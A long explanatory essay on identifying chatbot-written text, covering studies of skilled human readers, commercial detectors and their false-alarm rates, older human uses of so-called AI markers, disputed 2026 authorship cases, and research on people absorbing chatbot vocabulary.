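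The way the researchers chose their readers doesn't support the suggestion in the paper's title that using ChatGPT often is enough to acquire this skill. One of the five readers stood out in a pilot test. To find the other four, the researchers recruited ten people who edited chatbot text and used chatbots frequently, and gave them five of the hardest articles. Five failed, and a sixth missed the pass mark of 54 out of 60 on the full first round, which left four. The five readers' first-round scores are also inflated, because those scores were used to select them. In the later rounds, which are a fairer test, their vote was right on 239 of 240 articles.

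Individually, the five readers were less accurate. On average, each caught 130 of the 150 machine articles and mistook 8 of the 150 human articles for machine text. One reader took contractions and slang as signs of a human author, which worked until o1-pro began to write informally. That reader then caught only 5 machine articles out of 30, down from 28, and none in the last round.

The majority vote was more accurate than the individual readers because they made different mistakes. Only one reader noticed that about two-thirds of the GPT-4o and Claude articles featured someone called Emily or Sarah. Another concentrated on whether quotations sounded natural, and a third on how the article flowed. If five readers each mistake one in 18 human-written articles for machine text, and their mistakes are independent, a majority will misjudge only about one in 600. Real readers' mistakes are probably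 less independent, because some people's prose looks machine-made to everyone.

Many of the signs these readers named are on the popular list. They mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations and sentence structure, such as "not only... but also" and groups of three, in 36%. Words on the list also misled them, typically when a journalist had used "delve" or "crucial". The readers who did no better than chance also paid attention to vocabulary, but they suspected any fancy word, while the skilled readers knew which words chatbots overused.

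Other clues are harder to put on a list. The skilled readers noticed that every expert in an article spoke in the same voice, or that a reporter's plain "says" kept turning into "notes" and "explains". They commented on originality in nearly a quarter of their explanations, for example that an article contained no surprises or humour. Contrary to the popular list, they considered dashes a human habit and perfect grammar a sign of a machine, though Wikipedia's editors reject perfect grammar as a sign.

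Five people are too few to show how common the skill is, and all of them were native speakers judging professionally edited American journalism, so the result might not carry over to student essays or social media posts. The models are also two years old. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports that two researchers looking for chatbot answers in an online survey that year judged by eye with considerable success. They attributed this mainly to respondents making no effort to hide their chatbot use, and expected the method to work "if only for the moment". None of these later studies tested a panel like the original five on text from the chatbots of late 2026.

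### How a detector differs from a checklist

Pangram, a commercial detector, is a neural network that learned from examples. Like other leading detectors, it doesn't work by counting words such as "tapestry". Its developers, Emi and Spero, describe the training in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024). They started with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier. For each document in a sample of these, they had chatbots write a text on the same subject, then trained the network to tell the two apart. Because the subjects match, the network can't succeed by learning which topics chatbots are often asked about.

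Next, they ran the network on a large pool of human documents, added the ones it wrongly flagged as machine-written to the training examples, each with a new machine counterpart, and trained the network again. If it had flagged an old hotel review because the review was full of words like "vibrant", that review would go back into training labelled as human, beside a machine's review of the same kind of hotel, and the network would have to find some other difference between them. Checklists have no such step, since their compilers add a sign when they see it in machine text and seldom look for human texts that contain it.

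GPTZero, another commercial detector, uses a language model to estimate how predictable each word is and how much that predictability varies through the text, on the theory that machine prose is more evenly predictable. But text that was in the model's training data is also predictable to it. Emi and Spero give the Declaration of Independence as an example, and in 2023 several news outlets reported that detectors had flagged the US Constitution.

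Neither method needs the visible signs that readers mention. For their benchmark, Emi and Spero removed emoji, standardised quotation marks and deleted openings such as "Sure! Here is an essay", so that no detector could gain an advantage by spotting them.

A detector that gives only a score leaves its user without an explanation. *Show, Don't TELL* (Creo and Ranganath, 2026) describes a hypothetical professor who accuses a student because a detector rated an essay "95% AI", then can't defend the accusation at a hearing because she has only that number. Creo and Ranganath built a detector that marks suspicious passages and explains why it marked them. It caught 64% of machine texts at a setting that wrongly flags 1% of human ones.

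Detectors vary widely in quality, so a flag is not informative unless one knows which detector produced it. Creo and Ranganath compared 16 detectors, including their own, on the same 5,000 texts. The best had a 0.93 probability of scoring a random machine text higher than a random human one, and the worst had 0.52, which is almost the same as guessing. Published scores can also be unreliable. Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.99 on the same measure in the paper that introduced it, but between 0.46 and 0.84 in three later papers by other researchers.

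### How often detectors are wrong

In 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tested three commercial detectors on 495 human passages of about 500 words, written before 2022 by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Epoch also had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write 297 passages from a short request, and another 297 after reading five samples of an author's work.

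| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged (of 495) | Missed, short request (of 297) | Missed, author's samples shown (of 297) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| GPTZero | 0 | 2 | 32 |
| Originality.ai | 19 | 1 | 53 |

Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false alarms were on fiction. A detector with no false alarms in 495 passages could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 3 divided by 495, or about 0.6%, by a standard rule of thumb, and perhaps a little higher because each author supplied five passages. At 0.6%, a batch of 1,000 texts, ten of them written by machines, could produce about six false accusations alongside ten correct ones. The passages also came from accomplished writers, so the error rate may be higher on other people's prose, such as essays by non-native speakers, which some earlier detectors often flagged.

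The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* calculates that the detectors missed an average of 38 out of 297 passages, or 13%, when the models had seen samples of an author's writing. Scientific writing was the hardest to judge, with each detector missing 24% to 29% of the imitations, compared with 1% to 5% in fiction. This may be because the conventions of scientific papers leave human authors less room to sound different from a model. Epoch's staff counted a "mixed" verdict as a miss, and a more lenient count would lower Pangram's misses from 10% to 6%. On either count, a flag from Pangram or GPTZero is much stronger evidence than the absence of one.

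A later, larger test, *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), used 36,427 documents from 24 public collections. Pangram's newest version caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts and flagged none of the 9,687 English documents known to be written by people. By the same rule of thumb, its actual false alarm rate is below about 0.03% for texts like these, which would mean fewer than one false accusation in the batch of 1,000. One of the researchers works for Pangram, and the company may have trained the detector on some of these public texts.

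Surprisingly, ordinary chatbots did equally well. Given one short request and no examples, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon also caught 97% of the machine texts and wrongly flagged only one human document. Chatbots gained this ability recently. On a sample of 860 documents, accuracy at judging who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2.

Text that a person and a model produced together remains harder to identify. When a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or polished the prose, Fable 5.2 identified the machine's part in 81% of cases, compared with 96.5% when a model had done everything. Some of that gap comes from the definition of machine-written text. Desai and colleagues count any passage that has been through a model as machine-written, even if the model changed 2% of the words, whereas Pangram labels text as AI-assisted only above a threshold of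 editing.

### The list or the trained judgement

After four rounds, Russell and colleagues paid their skilled readers to write down the clues they used, and organised the answers into a guide. Like Wikipedia's, it includes "delve" and "tapestry", bold labels followed by colons, and conclusions that tie everything up. To test the guide itself, they gave it to GPT-4o and asked it to judge the same 300 articles.

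| Judge | Machine articles caught (of 150) | Human articles wrongly flagged (of 150) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of the five readers | 149 | 0 |
| Average single reader of the five | 130 | 8 |
| Pangram, the version of the time | 147 | 3 |
| GPT-4o without the guide | 107 | 10 |
| GPT-4o with the guide | 114 | 13 |

With the guide, GPT-4o caught seven more machine-written articles but also wrongly flagged three more human-written ones. The likelihood ratio fell from about 11 to 9, so its verdicts became slightly weaker evidence. A change this small could be due to chance, but a guide that captured the readers' skill should have helped much more.

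In the last round, the researchers gave the guide to o1-pro and told it to avoid every sign listed there. GPT-4o, using the guide, recognised one of the resulting 30 articles as machine-written, while the five readers, deciding by vote, recognised all 30. The readers had evidently been using clues they hadn't written down, or could find new ones when the old ones disappeared. For example, they noticed that these articles attached titles such as "Dr." and "Prof." to people's names far more often than journalists do.

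Readers who rely on a list of typical chatbot words can also do worse when the model changes. One of the five readers relied on such words more than the others did and had only ever used ChatGPT. When the articles came from Claude, this reader caught 80% of them, down from 97% in the first round, and mistook nine of the 30 human-written articles for AI text, up from none. Three others had never used Claude either, but each caught at least 29 of its 30 articles.

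GPT-4o was a poor judge, and a better one might have got more out of the same guide. But the improvement since then hasn't come from better lists, because Desai and colleagues gave every model the same request, with no signs to look for, and the newer models judged better. When asked for reasons, the models often cited the same passages, and some of their reasons, such as hedged claims, would fit on a popular list. They agreed less about which evidence was decisive. An explanation can therefore describe the text accurately without giving someone else a method to follow.

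The evidence favours trained judgement over the list of signs, whether the judge is a person who works with chatbot prose or a program trained on matched examples. The list is still useful for pointing out what looks odd in a text. People who rely on it without that experience do little better than chance in most of these tests, and they can't tell that they are doing badly. The four readers who were close to guessing rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 on average, and the five skilled readers rated theirs at 4.4. The only way to find out whether a reader is skilled would be to test them on texts whose authors are known.

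## Who wrote this way before chatbots existed?

Lists of signs of AI writing can mislead even careful readers, partly because people wrote this way long before 2022. Most of the signs are habits of particular kinds of writing, such as speeches, press releases and school essays, and some are very old.

### Dated examples

The table gives older examples of the three most notorious markers. The line from Plato appears in Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026), and the full text of the advertisement is in CBS Sports' *Nike releases Colin Kaepernick ad to debut during Falcons-Eagles, featuring Serena, LeBron* (2018).

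| Date | Text | Wording | Marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 370 BC | Plato's *Phaedrus*, in a 19th-century translation | "not truth, but only the semblance of truth" | "Not X but Y" |
| 1599 | Antony's funeral speech in *Julius Caesar* | "Friends, Romans, countrymen" | Rule of three |
| 1611 | King James Bible, Gospel of Matthew | "not to send peace, but a sword" | "Not X but Y" |
| 1851 | *Moby-Dick* | "Some years ago—never mind how long precisely—" | Em dash |
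| 1863 | Lincoln's Gettysburg Address | "we can not dedicate—we can not consecrate—we can not hallow" | Em dash and rule of three |
| 2018 | Nike advertisement | "is not an insult, it's a compliment" | "It's not X, it's Y" |

These examples show that the patterns did not begin with machines, but famous lines are poor evidence of how ordinary people wrote. Counts are more useful, and they show that how often people use a marker depends heavily on the kind of text. In Boggia's samples, for example, people used negative parallelism nearly twice as often in speeches as in informal answers to questions.

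### Why some kinds of writing are full of markers

Listeners can't turn back a page, so orators and preachers repeat a point in slightly different words and use contrasts that are easy to remember. When Lincoln followed "dedicate" with "consecrate" and "hallow" at Gettysburg, the extra verbs gave the crowd time to take in the thought.

A company that opens a car park has to persuade journalists that this is news, so its press release may call the opening a milestone "underscoring our commitment to the community". Wikipedia's editors object to this kind of trailing "-ing" clause, but a public relations officer might write one several times a week.

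Academic writers use many nominalisations because they often need to refer back to a whole process. After "the city expanded", a historian can begin the next sentence with "This expansion". They also often rule out misreadings, with phrases such as "rather than".

Fan fiction, the stories that amateurs write about existing characters, has its own stock phrases. Well before ChatGPT, readers were joking about characters who let out a breath they didn't know they were holding. Fan fiction writers also use dashes for interrupted speech and sudden thoughts.

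People mostly keep such habits to the kinds of writing they suit. Reinhart and colleagues found that people use "tapestry" mainly in fiction, for example, so the word can be odd in a news report but not in a fantasy novel.

### A Kenyan classroom

In 2025, the Kenyan writer Marcus Olang' spent days on a proposal, and the recipient asked him to rewrite it "with a more human touch" because it sounded like ChatGPT. He responded by publishing *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT. ChatGPT Writes Like Me* (Olang', 2025), which traces his style to the composition paper in the exam that Kenyan children took at the end of primary school.

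Pupils had forty minutes to write a composition, and the mark out of 40 could help decide which secondary school they went to. Under strict unwritten rules, a composition should open with a proverb, and a clever pupil would return to it at the end. Characters "strode purposefully" instead of walking, and pupils filled exercise books with lists of such "wow words". Teachers wanted a topic sentence in each paragraph and a linking phrase between paragraphs. They read the best compositions from earlier years aloud as models.

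Olang' says that groups of three and "not only X, but also Y" are normal in Kenyan classrooms and offices. He attributes the style to the formal English of colonial administrators, missionaries and headmasters. After independence, mastering that English still helped people get into university and find good jobs, so schools kept teaching it.

He argues that language models sound like a pupil with an A in English composition because they learn from books, academic papers and legal documents, which are mostly formal. In his view, the person who asked for a rewrite noticed a real resemblance but was wrong about its cause.

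His essay gives good grounds for thinking that people can learn much of the popular list of AI markers at school. These markers are presumably common among people with his education, so they are weak evidence that any one of them used a chatbot. But he is only one professional writer, and he offers no counts. Someone could measure the resemblance by comparing exam compositions from before 2022 with chatbot essays on the same titles.

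The essay doesn't establish where the chatbot's style came from. Olang's theory is that the two styles are alike because both draw on an older one. But formal training text can't be the whole explanation, because base models learn from that text too and mostly don't share the chatbots' habits. There is also no good evidence so far that chatbots took their vocabulary from the English of African raters.

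Alternatively, the two styles may have developed separately under similar pressure. Examiners marking school compositions and raters scoring chatbot answers both have to judge quality quickly, and both may reward impressive words and a tidy structure. This is a guess, but it would explain why ChatGPT's prose resembles the writing taught in Kenyan schools even if neither influenced the other.

### Detectors and non-native English

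Olang' expects detectors to misjudge people like him. Some detectors look for predictable words and sentences of even length, and his teachers rewarded both.

The best-known evidence is *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, published by Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues in 2023. On average, the seven detectors they tested wrongly flagged more than half of 91 essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. They flagged very few essays by American eighth-graders. But the two groups wrote on different subjects and for different purposes, so differences in their English may not explain the whole gap.

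Park, Jeong and Kim's *Style as a Confound* (2026) avoided this problem by comparing each text with an edited version of itself. Wordvice, an editing company, supplied 135,389 documents by non-native speakers, mostly academic papers and application essays from 2018 to 2025, along with the versions its native-speaking editors had returned. In a typical document, editors added or deleted characters equal to 17.5% of the original length. The company let them use AI grammar checkers for mechanical errors but banned AI rewriting. Both versions had the same author and content, so a detector that responded only to who wrote the text should have scored them about the same.

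To judge whether a shift in a detector's scores was large enough to matter, Park and colleagues calculated its effect size, which compares the average change in score with how much the scores vary. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Only seven of the 13 detectors reached 0.2.

| Detector | Documents flagged before editing | Documents flagged after editing | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
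| BiScope | 1.7% | 1.2% | −0.45 |
| MAGE | 19.2% | 8.5% | −0.31 |
| RADAR | 76.0% | 71.3% | −0.24 |
| LastDE+ | 20.1% | 25.9% | +0.24 |
| Log-rank | 100% | 100% | +0.24 |
| GLTR | 99.8% | 99.9% | +0.30 |
| Entropy | 99.8% | 99.9% | +0.40 |

The same edits lowered the AI scores from three of these detectors and raised the scores from four. Each detector seems to respond to its own mix of stylistic features. If detectors simply penalised non-native English, a native speaker's corrections should have lowered every score. Heavier editing also had a larger effect. MAGE's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.03 in the most lightly edited fifth of the documents and by 0.21 in the most heavily edited fifth.

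The flagging rates themselves are harder to interpret. About 77% of the documents date from before 2023, when almost no author could have used a chatbot, and on those the rates ran from 0% to 100%. But Park and colleagues converted every detector's score to one scale and applied the same cut-off, so a rate of 100% may come from a badly placed cut-off. They also had no machine-written texts, so although Binoculars, another detector, flagged almost nothing, we don't know whether it would have flagged a chatbot's paper.

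The study included no commercial detectors, so its results may not apply to Pangram or GPTZero. One of its three authors works for Wordvice. The study does show that editing can change some detectors' results even when the author stays the same. A researcher who hires an editor can't know in advance whether the corrections will make a journal's detector more likely to classify the paper as human-written.

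### Three accusations of 2026

In May 2026 Nike congratulated the tennis player Jannik Sinner on X with the words "This isn't just history — it's his story in the making." Another user complained that Nike had let a "GPT AI-ism" through, without saying which feature they meant, and hundreds of people responded. Fast Company Middle East's *The AI backlash is a danger for every brand now* attributes the complaint to the "it isn't Y, it's Z" construction and finds it unconvincing because writers used that construction long before AI. Creative Bloq's *Has the war on AI writing gone too far?* (2026) and MediaPost's *The AI Accusation Era Is Here, And Brands Aren't Ready* both attribute it to the em dash.

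Nike did not respond when Fast Company Middle East asked for comment, so the caption is the only public evidence. Nike's 2018 advertisement with the American football player Colin Kaepernick rejects one idea in favour of another eight times in about 210 words. It ends, "Don't ask if your dreams are crazy. Ask if they're crazy enough." This doesn't prove that a person wrote the Sinner caption, but a Nike copywriter could easily have written it without a chatbot.

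The dispute over the Commonwealth Short Story Prize lasted much longer. In May its judges named "The Serpent in the Grove", by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir, the best entry from the Caribbean, and the literary magazine Granta published it. On 18 May Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania who studies AI, posted that the story looked entirely machine-written. According to Global Voices, much of the early criticism concerned syntax, especially dashes and descriptions of the form "not this, but that". A critic in New Statesman's *Don't blame AI for bad writing* (2026) objected first to the humming in the story's opening sentence, which returns in the last.

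Readers also shared results from detectors. Granta put the story through Claude and got the answer that it was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". Sigrid Rausing of Granta said the judges might have rewarded AI plagiarism, and that perhaps nobody would ever know.

Nazir insists the story is his own work. On LinkedIn, he argued that detectors are unreliable on highly polished human prose. He told the Observer that chronic health conditions prevent him from typing at a desk for long, so he dictates to speech-to-text software and does little editing by keyboard. According to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026), he later said he had written six or seven drafts, often by dictating into his phone.

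The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, spent a month reviewing all the regional winners. Its staff interviewed the writers and examined drafts, notes and time-stamped documents. They ran no detectors, citing the writers' rights over unpublished work and saying such tools can't provide conclusive evidence on their own. In the Foundation's *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (2026), its director-general said she was satisfied that AI was not used to write the winning stories. Granta had meanwhile ended its partnership with the competition, and Nazir went on to win the overall prize. In August the Foundation stood by the outcome but postponed opening the 2027 prize until January to review its rules, according to The Art Hub's *Commonwealth Short Story Prize suspends 2027 edition over 2026 AI issues* (2026).

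Drafts and interviews are better evidence of authorship than another reading of the finished story. But the Foundation was reviewing its own judges' decision, and its statement doesn't describe what the drafts showed. On the other side, a flag from a good detector is stronger evidence than a count of dashes. The syntax that started the argument can't show which side is right.

The accusation against the novel *Daggermouth* depended less on the popular list. *AI book witch hunt* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) recounts that The Atlantic's Will Oremus wrote about a preprint by Tuhin Chakrabarty suggesting that a chatbot wrote part of the book. Chakrabarty relied on the AI detector Pangram and on rare expressions. The novelist, H.M. Wolfe, denies the claim, and readers on BookTok, TikTok's book community, defended her. A rare expression is good evidence of chatbot writing only if it is also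 rare in comparable novels by people.

### The average writer is the wrong comparison

A likelihood ratio compares how often a feature appears in chatbot text and in human text. The human text should come from people who might have written the passage in question, which for a Nike caption means people who write advertising, not the average person. Many accusers instead reason that most people don't write like this, so a machine probably did.

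How strongly a phrase suggests a chatbot depends on which human writing it is compared with. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that "it's not X, it's Y" appears in 40% of chatbot captions, 5% of all posts by people and 30% of slogans by professional copywriters. A reader initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a chatbot wrote the Nike caption. Because the pattern is 8 times as common in chatbot captions as in people's posts, comparing the caption with all posts raises that chance to 77%, while comparing it with copywriters' slogans, where the ratio is 1.3, raises it only to 36%.

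Global Voices counted about 28 dashes in Nazir's 3,385-word story, or 8.3 per 1,000 words. That is 14 times the rate the Pew Research Center found on web pages from early 2023, and close to the rate in essays by Claude Opus 4.6. But it is less than three times the average of Freeburg's eight published essays, one of which had twice Nazir's rate. A better comparison would use literary short stories from before 2022, ideally including some by Nazir.

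Comparing a text with its genre also has limits, because a chatbot can imitate the genre. The critic Lina Abushouk, quoted in Global Voices, argues that a model asked for postcolonial Caribbean fiction produces the most probable version of it, with the usual landscape, labour and poverty. She argues that prize judges already expected these features from human writers. If she is right, a story that closely fits the formula could come from a chatbot or from a person who knows what wins prizes.

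The author's earlier writing is more specific, and O'Sullivan, a scholar who has written about the Nazir case, suggests using stylometry on it, which means counting very common words such as "the" and "of", much as Mosteller and Wallace did for the *Federalist* papers. The samples have to be of the same kind, though. Erica Wagner, who interviewed Nazir for the Observer, noticed that his first LinkedIn message to her had misspellings and poor grammar, and wondered whether this was relevant to his polished story. But someone sending a quick message has little reason to write as carefully as he would in the seventh draft of a competition entry.

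## Are people picking up chatbot style without meaning to?

People who learned formal English at school, or who write speeches for a living, already wrote this way before chatbots existed. Other people never did, but they now read chatbot answers every day and may be picking up the wording without noticing. If many are, the markers are becoming more common in human writing and are weaker evidence that a chatbot wrote a text.

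This absorption is hard to observe in published text. Suppose a scientist's papers never contained "underscore" until 2024. She may have pasted in a sentence from ChatGPT, let it polish one of her own, or typed the word herself because she had read it hundreds of times. The paper would look the same in each case, and a count over a million papers would include all three.

### Counting the words that shouldn't be there

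The best-known way of tracing chatbots in published text borrows from epidemiology. To estimate how many people a pandemic killed, researchers compare the number of deaths with the number that earlier years would lead them to expect. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, did the same with words. They took 14.4 million English abstracts from PubMed, an index of biomedical research, and calculated what share of each year's abstracts contained each word. Then they extended the trend from 2021 and 2022 to 2024 and compared it with the actual figure:

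excess gap = observed share − expected share

excess ratio = observed share ÷ expected share

The ratio of actual to expected use is better for picking out rare words such as "delves", which was 28 times as common in 2024 as the trend predicted. The gap between actual and expected use is better for common words such as "potential", which appeared in a share of abstracts 4.5 percentage points higher than expected.

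Words can suddenly become popular for other reasons too, so Kobak and colleagues ran the same test on every year from 2013. "Ebola" jumped in 2015 and "Zika" in 2017, and at the height of the Covid pandemic in 2021 there were 189 excess words. Nearly all the pandemic words named things that scientists were studying. The first half of 2024 produced 382 excess words, and 319 of them were style words, mostly verbs. No disease or discovery explains why "showcasing" was ten times as common as expected, so chatbots are by far the most likely cause.

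Kobak and colleagues then make a less secure inference from the gap for "potential", that at least 4.5% of abstracts went through a chatbot. Combining 222 rarer words raised that minimum to 11%, and a separate group of ten common words gave almost the same figure. The journal version, *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025), gives a minimum of 13.5%. They call the figure a lower bound because a chatbot can edit an abstract without adding any of the listed words. But if some researchers had started writing "potential" more often by themselves, the gap would include their abstracts too, and the true share of chatbot-edited abstracts could be below the supposed minimum.

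### How absorption would change the estimates

Two of the same researchers have since extended the method to whole papers. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, studied 1.19 million open-access papers from 2017 to 2025. They treat each year's papers as a mixture:

observed share = (1 − β) × human share + β × machine share

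Here β is the proportion of papers that had a chatbot's help, and each "share" is the proportion of papers containing a given word. Nobody knows the machine share, but it can't be more than 100%. Putting in that maximum gives a minimum for β:

β ≥ (observed share − human share) ÷ (1 − human share)

Half of the abstracts from December 2025 contained "these", while the trend from 2018 to 2022 predicted a third. Dividing the excess by the share expected not to contain the word (0.17 ÷ 0.67) implies that at least 25% of the abstracts were written with a chatbot's help. By combining many marker words, Holzwarth and colleagues concluded that 89% of full papers from that month had signs of such help.

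This formula's human share comes from an old trend, so it describes people who have never been influenced by a chatbot. Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge that people may be copying chatbot words or deliberately avoiding them, and that which effect is stronger is unclear. They believe both are smaller and slower than the effect of chatbot editing.

Even a small amount of copying would change estimates of chatbot use, though. The comparison between countries used a fixed list of 251 markers. In 2022, 83% of papers already contained at least one of them, and in 2025 the figure was 95%. This gave an estimate that 68% of the 2025 papers had a chatbot's help, which implies that about 84% would have contained a marker anyway. If people had picked up enough chatbot style to raise that 84% to 90%, the estimate would fall to 50%. If they had avoided the markers in their own writing, it would rise.

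Other evidence suggests that editing accounts for most of the rise. Holzwarth and colleagues note that over 70% of respondents to a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley used a chatbot for writing assistance. They also estimate that 37% of 2025 papers from mainly English-speaking countries had a chatbot's help, compared with 72% of those from the rest of the world. This gap is more ambiguous evidence. Scientists who find English difficult have good reason to ask a chatbot to polish their writing, but they might also pick up the chatbot's vocabulary more quickly because they are still learning English.

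Matching the new words to those a chatbot favours doesn't show whether people used a chatbot or absorbed its style, either. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* compares language-technology papers from before and after ChatGPT's release, and also has GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 passages from the older ones. Words such as "comprehensive" and "utilize" became more common in the papers, and several of the words with the largest increases were also among those the model tended to add. This is good evidence that the vocabulary came from chatbots, but scientists who had absorbed it would produce the same match. The paper acknowledges that frequent exposure may lead researchers to adopt the style unconsciously.

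### Markers on the web

The same question arises with ordinary web pages. In a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater and colleagues counted four kinds of marker on pages published since ChatGPT's release. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures on the assumptions that people's habits haven't changed since early 2023, that machines wrote a third of the text by early 2026, and that machine-written text accounts for the whole rise in markers.

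| Marker | Uses per 10,000 words, early 2023 | Early 2026 | Rate that machine text would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Em dash | 5.8 | 11.2 | 22 |
| Oxford comma (before the last item in a list) | 34.0 | 55.5 | 98 |
| "AI vocabulary" (27 words and phrases) | 11.9 | 26.0 | 54 |
| "Not just X, it's Y" | 0.9 | 2.4 | 5.3 |

Machine text could account for the whole increase, even if people haven't absorbed any chatbot style. To do so, it would need about 2.2 em dashes per 1,000 words, and in Freeburg's experiment GPT-4o wrote 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 9.1. It would also need to use "not just X, it's Y" at about six times the human rate, which is within the range researchers have measured for recent models. But absorption could still be responsible for part of the increase, since the rates in machine-written web pages may be lower than in those experiments.

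The starting figures are also uncertain. According to Pew's methodology, only 10% to 15% of the pages carry a date, and few of the dated pages in an early 2023 sample could have been published after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. The rate for AI vocabulary rose from 11.9 to 21.4 in the first six months, then much more slowly. The small early samples may explain part of that jump.

The Pew study can't separate people who use a chatbot from people who sound like one. Its detector classifies pages by their wording, and it flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, which were probably human-written. If people absorbed enough of the style, the detector might flag more human-written pages, and Pew would count them as machine-written. Counting the markers only on pages the detector did not flag would be more informative. A rise there would suggest absorption, though some of it could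 come from machine text the detector missed.

### Writing styles becoming more alike

If people are absorbing chatbot style, their writing might also become less varied. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues looked for this in more than 880,000 texts in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026). They scored the complexity of the writing in each text from three of their collections (Reddit stories, local news from the American site Patch, and computer science abstracts), then calculated how much the scores varied between texts each month.

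After ChatGPT's release, variation declined in all three. Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), a summary for journalists, says that chatbot use reduced the complexity of language over time, but the researchers measured how much complexity varied. Everyone's prose could become more complex while the differences between writers shrank.

Variation among the abstracts was already falling before ChatGPT's release and then fell faster. Among the Reddit stories, it fell gradually, starting only after the release. At Patch, it dropped sharply at the time of the release and then declined slowly. Reporters would need time to absorb a new style, so absorption is a poor explanation for the sharp drop. The drop also came early for widespread chatbot use, so a change at Patch itself may be responsible.

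Sourati and colleagues then tested whether the share of texts that a detector classified as machine-written helped predict later changes in variation, beyond what past variation predicted. It did for the abstracts, with a delay of up to five months, and for Reddit, with a delay of up to 20 months, but not for Patch. The Reddit result may reflect accidental patterns, because a test with so long a delay has to estimate about 40 quantities from some 60 months of data.

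In a clearer experiment, they asked GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro to polish texts from before ChatGPT, with neutral requests such as improving the grammar or clarity. The meaning hardly changed, but the variation in complexity between texts fell by 21% to 50%, depending on the model and the collection. Chatbot editing can therefore make writing more uniform even if nobody's own habits change.

Neither part of the study measures whether people are absorbing chatbot style. The monthly figures mix edited and unedited writing, and the experiment includes no human writing from after ChatGPT's release. To find out whether people's own writing is converging, researchers would need texts they know were written unaided, such as handwritten exam essays from before and after 2022.

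### Listening to people talk

Speech is closer than writing to people's own language, though some of it is scripted. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, studied more than 30,000 papers and 1,000 talks from machine learning conferences and found that words such as "significant" had become more common in both. Conference speakers often prepare their wording, perhaps with a chatbot, so some of the talks may be machine text read aloud.

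Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, tried to exclude prepared speech. In the July 2026 version of their paper, they started from 1.4 million podcast episodes and kept those with at least two speakers taking turns. Three people then rated 399 episodes as scripted or spontaneous, listening for signs of improvisation such as "um", repetitions and self-corrections. A program trained on these ratings classified the rest with about 90% accuracy. This left 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours of talk.

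The researchers chose which words to track by asking three OpenAI models to polish scientific abstracts, then scoring each word by how much more often it appeared in the polished versions than in the originals. "Delve" scored highest. If they had instead searched the podcasts for words that had become more common, they would have found some whether or not chatbots were the cause. "Python" and "GPU", for example, also became more common, because people were talking more about machine learning.

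They then estimated how often people would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never come out. A simple trend line might miss other changes in podcasting, so they used a synthetic control, a stand-in made by blending the usage of other words. They looked for words that chatbots neither overuse nor underuse and whose popularity had changed in a similar way to that of "delve" over the previous six years. The blend consisted mostly of "arc", "dose", "convey", "trauma" and "Mars". These words are deliberately unrelated in meaning to "delve". If people were saying "delve" in place of "explore", then "explore" would become rarer, and using it as a comparison would exaggerate the rise of "delve".

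| Podcast category | Use of "delve" compared with the blend, 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% |
| Education | +32% |
| Business | +31% |
| All categories (a general sample) | +9% |
| Sports | −7% |

The figures for the general sample and for sports are small enough to be due to chance. For science and technology, Yakura and colleagues repeated the procedure on 100 of the comparison words, and none departed from its own blend as strongly as "delve" did. "Delve" later fell below its expected level in these podcasts.

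Other chatbot words rose as well. Of the 36 that the models favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts relative to their blends, 13 of them by clearly more than the estimate's uncertainty. Words that the models avoided did not become rarer. The researchers repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out on each of 28 earlier dates and found no similar rise. "Underscore" became rarer in speech although it was one of the words the models favoured most, so people evidently don't pick up everything that chatbots overuse.

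### Could hidden scripts explain the rise?

The screen for unscripted speech makes mistakes, and a few chatbot-written scripts might be enough to produce the result. If 10% of the episodes that passed the screen were scripted and nothing had changed in the other 90%, "delve" would have to be about 5.4 times as common in the scripted episodes as before to rise by 44% overall. That is conceivable, since "delves" reached 28 times its expected level in biomedical abstracts.

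Introductions are a particular problem because the raters and the program checked only the middle of each episode, to avoid opening and closing remarks, while the word counts seem to cover whole episodes. An episode counts if the word occurs in it at least once. If a host read "today we delve into the world of sleep" from a chatbot's draft and then chatted freely for an hour, the episode would pass the screen and add to the total. Counting words only in the part that the program checked would remove this doubt.

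Some evidence makes it less likely that scripts explain the whole effect. Excluding the ten channels that used "delve" most left the rise about the same, so a handful of scripted shows can't be responsible. The rising words also include "alongside" and "hinges", which seem less typical of a polished introduction than "groundbreaking" or "innovative". Speakers in these podcasts are probably picking up chatbot words, but the effect for "delve" may be smaller than 44%.

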